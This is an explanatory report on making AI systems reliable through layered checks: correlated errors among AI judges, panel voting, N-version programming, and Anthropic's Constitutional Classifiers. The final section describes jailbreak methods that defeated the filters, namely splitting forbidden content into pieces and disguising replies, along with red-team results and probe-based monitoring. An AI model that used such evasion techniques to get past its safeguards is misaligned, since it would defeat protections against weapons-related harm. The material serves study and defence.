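The central premise is better supported than the exact curve. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Measurements across many more models give evidence about how large the correlation usually is.

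### Blind spots set a ceiling

Some errors may get past a checker every time. Let *w* be the share of the generator's errors that lie in such a blind spot. Their *p* is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. As *k* grows, the other errors disappear and the share that survives falls towards *w*, but never below it. The reliability therefore cannot exceed

ceiling = *c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*)*w*)

If half of the answers are correct and checks of the same kind all miss the same tenth of the errors, at most 91% of the accepted answers will be correct, however many of these checks are added.

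In the shop, suppose that 5 of the 50 bad drafts rest on a misreading of the policy that the verifier shares. The verifier always passes those 5, and each of the other 45 has a one in nine chance of passing, which gives the 10 bad drafts accepted in the original example. A second call to the verifier would leave 5.6 bad drafts on average, a third would leave 5.1, and a hundredth would still leave 5. The second call is probably worth making, but the third removes only about half a bad draft more on average.

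Han concludes that once correlation is high, a developer should change the kind of check instead of adding more, for example by using another family of models or another source of evidence. For the shop, that might mean code that compares the delivery date with the refund period, since the code cannot share the verifier's misreading of a sentence. The advice follows from the formula, but the new checker must also be accurate enough to be useful.

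### When another check makes things worse

The ceiling assumes that checkers never block a correct answer, but real ones do. The verifier wrongly rejects 2% of the remaining good drafts on each call. With the blind spot of five drafts, the shop's failure rate falls from 1.06% after one call to 0.61% after two and 0.563% after three, then rises to 0.568% after four. The fourth call removes about 18 good drafts and almost no bad ones, so bad drafts make up a slightly larger share of what goes out. The rise is trivial, but the shop would pay for the extra call and leave about 18 more customers without a proper reply.

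Reliability can fall much further when correct answers also differ in how easily they pass. A correct but oddly phrased answer may face a high chance of rejection at every check. Letting *t* vary as well as *p* gives

odds after *k* checks = *c*/(1 − *c*) × (average of *t*^*k*) ÷ (average of *p*^*k*)

Another check helps only if it accepts a larger share of the surviving correct answers than of the surviving errors. Han considers a case where each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of errors on average, and half of the answers are again correct. Reliability is 69% after one check and peaks at 78.7% after five. The sixth check accepts about 78% of the surviving errors but only 76% of the surviving correct answers, so reliability starts to fall, reaching 62% after 20 checks. Even at the peak, only 18% of the correct answers have passed all five checks.

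Requiring a majority of checkers to accept, rather than all of them, blocks fewer correct answers but amplifies whatever most checkers believe. If each of nine judges has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer and they decide independently, the majority accepts it 73% of the time. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the best reliability a system can reach on a task when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Real AI judges met that condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions, so whether extra judges do harm depends on the task.

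### Withholding or retrying

What the user receives also depends on what the system does after a rejection. For example, a generator might get a hard question right 10% of the time, and a checker might accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the system withholds a rejected answer and stops, it delivers a right answer 9.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.95), a wrong one 18% of the time (0.90 × 0.20), and nothing the remaining 72.5% of the time.

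If the system instead asks the generator for a new answer after each rejection, the process ends only when the checker accepts something. Accepted answers are wrong with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.095), or about 65%. Let *a* = *ct* be the chance that a single try produces a right answer that the checker accepts, and *s* = *ct* + (1 − *c*)*p* the chance that it produces any accepted answer. Iyengar gives the chance of success within *N* tries as

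chance of delivering a right answer = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The last factor is the chance that at least one of the *N* tries is accepted. Replacing *a* with *s* − *a* gives the chance of delivering a wrong answer.

| Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| 10 | 33.2% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| No limit | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |

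Retrying raises the number of right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so on this question about two in three delivered answers are wrong whether the system tries once or a hundred times. If a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, the user is better off if the system delivers nothing.

Across a mixture of questions, retrying also makes the delivered answers less reliable. Suppose half of the questions are like this one and the generator gets the other half right 90% of the time. The share of delivered answers that are wrong rises from 17% with one try to 34% with unlimited retries. Answers to the easy questions are mostly accepted on the first try, so the later tries go to hard questions, where accepted answers are usually wrong. For a single question, rejecting correct answers in a retry loop only loses time, as Han says, but for a mixture like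 this it also reduces reliability.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), found this limit in programs that models wrote and unit tests checked. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the right ones. A faulty program can pass if the tests don't cover the fault, and retrying doesn't make the tests more thorough. When the researchers counted the harm done by wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also concluded that a weak model with unlimited tries could not match a sufficiently strong model with one. This agrees with the formula above, in which *a*/*s* for a given checker is lower when the generator is right less often.

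Adding checks to each try can lower the 65% rate of wrong answers on the hard question if the checks' errors are independent. Requiring two checks to accept an answer would reduce the rate to 29%, and requiring three would reduce it to 8%. The average number of answers the generator has to write would rise from 3.6 with one check to 7.9 with two and 10.8 with three. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact law for this tradeoff between accepted errors and retries. The tradeoff would be worse if the checkers' errors were correlated, for the reasons already described.

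In a practical test published in November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six ways of making a record-extraction system more reliable. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records rather than recovering lost accuracy, which left fewer but more trustworthy records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial extraction limited how many good records the system could produce. A system can appear to improve simply by delivering less, so InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the amount of usable output, as well as accuracy.

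### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority result. Some safety systems used two versions and stopped when they disagreed, much as a composite system withholds an answer. In one Swedish railway system, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red. Engineers usually calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

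John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had tested extensively.

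Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic for independence was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Using programs from different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those that had been analysed involved both universities.

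The published counts also show that redundancy would still have reduced failures. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If three versions picked at random had voted, at least two would have failed on about 37 in a million. That failure rate is about 19 times lower, but it would have been about 1 in a million if the versions had failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding, not the specification. They also suggested that unusual mistakes may be easier to find in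 ordinary testing, which would leave the common ones behind.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the technique still attacked the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

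A theory of why separate programmers fail together already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two programs written with no contact at all both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

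chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the failure rate predicted if the programs fail independently, and the variance is the excess over that prediction. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so keeping the programmers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently. Han's model uses the same mathematics but replaces inputs that are hard to process with wrong answers that are hard to catch.

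Eckhardt and Lee also showed how many extra versions this excess could require. In one example, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal was for a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs it took 17. If more than half of all programmers would write programs that fail on certain inputs, adding versions eventually makes the vote on those inputs worse. In another example, seven versions were better than any larger number. Eckhardt and Lee assumed the spread of difficulty in all these examples, because nobody had measured it.

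Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models remove much of the cost of writing many versions, but if the same inputs are hard for all of them, their versions will still fail together. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Showing with 95% confidence that two checkers jointly miss fewer than one wrong answer in a million would require testing them on about three million wrong answers without a joint miss. At the shop's error rate, that would mean testing some 60 million drafts.

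## Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models make some different mistakes, but they share far more mistakes than one would expect from models built by different developers. When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and this is most common among the most accurate models. A second model can still catch errors that the first misses, especially if it is better at the task or can look something up.

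### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, the paper measures how often they picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, random picking would give a 13% match rate, but the average pair matched 42% of the time.

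A verifier that answers the question itself and compares the two answers accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose it also gets half of the generator's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 60% of those. Its false acceptance rate is then 30%, compared with 17% if it picked its wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues tried a version of this by using one model's answers to mark other models. It scored weaker models too high, especially those from its own developer. It scored stronger models too low because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions that it had missed.

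Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy with more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were nearly 7 points for a shared developer and just over 1 for accuracy. On both leaderboards, the accurate models that a developer would most like to use as checkers make fewer errors, but when they are wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

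Some of these shared errors come from faulty test questions. The Hugging Face questions are from the MMLU-Pro test, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of them. On seven of those 160, at least 36 of the models picked the same answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Such questions are probably too rare to explain an average match rate of 42%. But they could exaggerate the link between accuracy and shared errors, because faulty answer keys account for a larger share of a model's recorded errors when it makes few real ones.

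Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link using a measure that corrects for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

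It is 0 for independent models and cannot exceed 1. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions. These results show only an association. To show that similarity causes the leniency, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

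### Nine judges, two votes

Developers who distrust a single AI judge often use a panel and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, read 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

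The calculation comes from survey statistics, where neighbours often give similar answers and so add less information than strangers would. Suppose there are *k* judges, and the errors of any two have correlation φ. If one vote has variance σ², the average of all *k* votes has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

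effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if the correlation φ between them is 0, and as one vote if it is 1. Kohli measured an average φ of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, or about 2.56, so at this correlation no number of judges would be worth three independent ones.

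| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | Effective votes at φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 2.37 | 4.17 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, the panel did better than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. A panel therefore makes sense for a developer who does not know which judge is best, but identifying the best judge may be a better use of the money than adding more judges.

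Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculated that if the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Using several families did little to prevent this. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Claude and Gemini were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

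Some of the overlap could come from ambiguous sentences, where a "wrong" judge sided with a minority of the human readers. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of readers agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. A more serious limit is that every task involved choosing between two or three labels, and judges may overlap less on open-ended work such as reviewing code. The number of effective votes also measures how much averaging evens out individual mistakes, so it does not convert directly into accuracy.

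Kohli estimated that ten human readers would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same material. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from a company that sells AI predictions of website tests, Dooskin (2026) found less independence among 15 experts who were asked which of two web pages had won more customers. The experts had about 1.8 effective votes, and a 16-vote AI panel had about 2. Dooskin's explanation is that the experts and the model had learned the same folk wisdom about web design. The panel's unanimous verdicts matched an earlier run on all 31 tests that the two runs shared, but they predicted the real winners no better than chance.

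### Pairing models from different families

A panel decides by majority vote, while a system like the shop's fails when the generator and the checker both accept something false. Gorbett and colleagues measured that kind of failure directly. They gave 15 open models from five families the same true and false claims, drawn from five datasets. To compare families, they used linear probes rather than the models' written verdicts. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true.

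Pairs of models from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation, but both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs, a difference small enough to be chance.

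The drop in correlation had so little effect because, under the joint failure formula, about half of the joint acceptances were the overlap expected by chance from the models' individual error rates. Lowering the correlation does not reduce that half. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. A developer therefore learns much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made each model. The models in this study judged fixed claims, and their errors might overlap more if one judged text that another had written.

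### Testing with opposite claims

Testing whether two models make the same mistakes normally takes examples with known answers, which are expensive and may not exist for a new product. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need known answers. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the tester does not need to know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one.

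Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The test detects these 6, which proves that the models jointly accept at least 6% of the false claims. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from correct answers without an answer key.

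The test can therefore prove that two models share errors, but it can't rule it out. It found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes". It is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, since a model can be consistently wrong. The claims in each pair also have to be true opposites, because if both were true, correct models would look wrong.

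The shop could apply the test by pairing "The policy allows this refund" with "The policy forbids this refund". If the generator and the verifier sometimes accept both claims, the shop can count these contradictions. But if they both misclassify a leak as ordinary wear, they will reject the first claim and accept the second, and the test won't detect their shared mistake.

### What a second reviewer catches

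*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in favour of a second model. It tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviewers saw the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

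But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In the same run, it found 64 errors on its own, while Claude's first review found 56. Song also tried two GPT-5.4 reviews, with complete results for 29 of the 30 pieces. They found 52.4% of the errors in those pieces, compared with 56.6% for the mixed pair, a difference that could be chance. Replacing one Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because the second model was different or because it was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, did not help. It scored lower than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work in a fresh session, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms.

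The two reviewers in the mixed pair also found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have. Two independent reviewers with the same individual detection rates would have found about 64% of the errors between them.

Other features of the experiment could have biased the result in either direction. An automatic matcher decided which findings counted, partly by comparing their wording with descriptions in Korean. In the main run, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so the matcher may have given Claude too little credit. Claude's results also varied between runs, from 29 errors to 56. On the other hand, according to Song's logs, Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions. The experiment therefore did not test mistakes that Claude had made without noticing, which a second model should help with most.

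### Disagreement as a warning sign

A second model can be useful even without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how much one model's answer surprises another. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a single pass over a finished answer shows how likely the second model would have been to write it. In one example, a Llama model answers confidently that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives that year a low probability. The surprise score is

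surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's words)

If the second model gives every word a probability of 0.5, the score is 2, and if it gives every word 0.1, the score is 10. (Strictly, models work with fragments of words.)

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise was higher for a randomly picked wrong answer than for a randomly picked right one 73% of the time. The generator's own uncertainty ranked the two correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second model did not have to be larger. When a Qwen model read answers from an OLMo model of the same size, the figure was 90%, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing. On trivia questions, the generator's own uncertainty sometimes worked better than the second model's surprise. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger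 ones may behave differently.

Kohli's panel also shows that disagreement is a sign of possible error. Its verdict was right 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when at least one dissented. In the shop, it would make sense to send an employee the drafts on which two models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that a draft is correct, because two models with the same misconception will agree.

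### Stronger generators make subtler errors

Checkers miss more errors from some models than from others. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to fail on harder problems, so the researchers compared only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

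Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators more often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. A strong generator is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it. The result reads like a good solution, so a checker may have to solve the problem correctly to find the mistake.

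This is a particular problem for cheap checkers. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers first and a checker decides which answers to send on to an expensive one. They used GPT-4o mini as the checker throughout and varied the generator. On school mathematics problems, the checker's false acceptance rate rose from 12% for a generator with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The rate was similar for an even larger generator. Faulty answer keys might account for some of the rise, as they might in the leaderboard data.

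A better generator also makes fewer errors, so users may still be better off. But a developer who upgrades the generator can't assume that the verifier will catch the same share of errors as before. In the shop, 10 of the 50 bad drafts in every 1,000 reached customers. Suppose a better generator gets only 20 wrong, but the verifier lets 55% of those through instead of 20%. Then 11 bad drafts reach customers, one more than before. The refund cap does not have this problem, because a more persuasive draft cannot change the amount that the code reads.

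A stronger checker can let through fewer wrong answers, but it may also reject correct ones. Rajput and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the checker on harder mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter generator, and the false acceptance rate fell from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, and it blocked roughly 15% of the correct ones. Every rejected answer goes to the expensive model, so nearly half of the questions ended up there and much of the intended saving was lost.

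A stronger checker helps less when the generator is also strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers of math solutions. With strong generators, neither checker raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points, and the gap between the two narrowed. Both studies used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. The difficulty may be greatest for the most capable generators, because no clearly better model exists to check them.

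A developer who measures quality by the checker's own verdicts will not notice the problem. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator on corrected answers, which made the generator worse. According to the checker's verdicts, about 3% of the answers users received were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

### When a second model adds information

A second model's accuracy often matters more than how different it is. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of two models to find false claims that both had accepted. It worked no better than a detector trained on the better model alone. Probes trained just to tell true claims from false ones did better than either detector. So the best way to find errors that two weak checkers share may be to use a stronger checker.

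Giving the second model different evidence may also help more than choosing one from a different developer. In most of these experiments, the models saw the same text and relied on what they had learned in training. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections they examined contained a mistake in the checker's own solution, and a calculator would have prevented some of these mistakes. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers raised 1,995 false alarms. In 136 of them, the reviewer appeared to claim that a real tool or feature did not exist, and a web search could have settled many of these cases. In the shop, a model that can read the courier's records can catch a wrong delivery date even if it shares all the generator's misconceptions. None of these studies compared the same checker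 with and without such tools, so they do not show how large the benefit is.

How often checkers catch an error also depends on what kind it is. Omissions are the hardest to catch because they leave nothing on the page to point to. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Six models caught between 70% and 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. People caught 69% of the contradictions and 39% of the omissions. Song found a similar gap, with GPT-5.4 catching 58% of the planted factual errors in an average review but only 21% of the missing features.

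Changing the checker's instructions helped much more than repeating the check. When Park and colleagues checked a smaller set of explanations five times each, 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five checks. With a general question about errors, the checker caught 31% of omissions. With a list of error types to look for, it caught 79% without raising more false alarms. Instructions that focused on omissions raised this to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the sound explanations.

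Suppose the shop's policy requires customers to return faulty goods, and a draft grants the kettle refund without mentioning this requirement. Every sentence in the draft is true, so a verifier that checks only for false claims will pass it. The verifier is more likely to catch the omission if its instructions list what every refund reply must include.

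## How well do content filters work around deployed models?

The best documented content filters stop most attempts to get the material they forbid. They now cost little to run and seldom block harmless requests, but skilled attackers can still defeat them, and each covers only a few kinds of harm. Most verifiers mainly have to catch ordinary mistakes, but some of a filter's users deliberately search for its blind spots. An attacker who finds one can use it again and tell others, so a low average false acceptance rate provides only limited reassurance.

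The most detailed evidence concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions.

### Two filters that each read half

The first version, from 2025, had one filter for the user's message and another for the model's reply. Anthropic wrote a list of rules in plain language, generated artificial examples from it, and trained the filters on them. Anthropic called this list a constitution, but it is not the constitution that describes Claude's character. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

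Anthropic reports that these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so they blocked about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training. In a public contest with cash rewards, testers found one universal jailbreak. The filters increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past these filters in further testing. One split the forbidden material into harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguised the reply so that it was recognisable only alongside the question. Both worked because neither filter checked the whole exchange.

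The shop's filters could have the same gap. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return an unwanted kettle after six months, and the draft reply is "Yes, that's fine." The question breaks no rule, and the reply alone contains no claim to check against the refund policy. Read together, they misstate the policy. Making each filter more accurate on its own half would not fix this, so a developer who splits a judgement between components has to make sure that at least one of them has all the information required to make it.

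These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the wide difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

### One filter for the whole exchange

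The redesign, published in January 2026, began by replacing the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the question. This exchange filter first checks the user's message and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it. It needed no special training, since the researchers just gave the old input filter the reply to read as well. But it cost 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model now read every reply.

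To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller filter in front, at about a third of the cost. It reads every exchange and passes roughly 10% to the larger filter. Because it escalates suspicious exchanges instead of blocking them, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But as with Claude Code's action checker, the second stage never examines what the first stage misses, so the researchers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected.

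If the larger filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses about 0.33 and the second adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, even though its filter is smaller. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange filter alone. Most of the saving came from a newer, better engineered version of the larger filter, which cut compute threefold by itself. Adding the smaller filter roughly halved what remained.

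### Reading the model's internal activity

The final design replaces the small filter with a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Gorbett and colleagues used to compare model families. The probe only has to compute a weighted sum of the internal activity that the generator already produces while writing a reply. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each fragment of a word, while a separate 4-billion-parameter filter needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

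After the *t*-th fragment, the probe's score is

*z*(*t*) = *W* · *ψ*(*t*) + *b*

where *ψ*(*t*) is the list of numbers that make up the model's internal activity at that point, and the weights *W* and the constant *b* come from training. A higher score means that harm is more likely.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a verdict before the reply is complete. Two replies might begin with the same harmless sentence, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive fragments, so that one odd fragment could not trigger a block. They also gave each position in the text a weight in training:

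weight(*t*) = exp(average score at *t*) ÷ sum of exp(average score) over all positions

Training gives most of the weight to positions the probe scores as likely harmful, so it barely penalises the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. But it heavily penalises confident false alarms, which suits a filter that can cut off a reply after a single alarm.

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to an external filter, a separate model that reads the text. The decision on those exchanges is then based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external filter's. The probe uses almost no computing, so the total is about 0.055 units per exchange, one eighth of the 0.43 units the previous arrangement used. Computing fell about 40-fold compared with the original exchange filter, but that filter used an unusually large amount. Compared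 with the 2025 design, the reduction is closer to 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% in computing if it were used with Claude Opus 4.

The probe also made the system more accurate. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, it did almost as well as the external filter, and the two together did much better than either alone. Pairing the external filter with a smaller one of the same kind helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues found that the external filter's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller filter's, which is when a second check should help most. However, they measured how similarly the components ranked the attacks, not how often both missed the same one. They also counted an attack as stopped if the filter triggered at any point in the reply, even though some of the answer might already have reached the user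 by then.

### Less separate than it looks

The best design is only partly separate from the model it guards, Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the combined score comes from that model's own internal activity. The rest comes from a filter that Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family.

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer who changes the generator has to train a new probe. That removes some of the advantage that Gravara and colleagues saw in safeguards that keep working when the generator changes. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its internal activity, so it could not build a probe at all. A probe may also have nothing to detect if the generator never learned that a procedure is dangerous.

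Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the results on saved attacks don't establish it, because none of those attackers was trying to fool a probe. The better supported explanation is that the probe and the external filter use different evidence. Two filters that read the same text overlapped more than a text filter and a probe did, even though all of them came from one company.

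### Do the test results show an improvement?

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to attack it (red-teaming). The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and the top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. A serious failure was an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The failure counts, refusal rates and costs below are from the paper. This report adds the 95% intervals, which show the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with each count.

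| Design | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Refusals in real use | Cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
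| Probe, then probe and filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The failure rate appears to halve with the exchange filter and fall by almost three quarters with the final design, but the counts are tiny and the intervals overlap heavily. If the exchange filter were exactly as easy to defeat as the old pair, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 25% of the time. The equivalent figure for the final design is about 15%.

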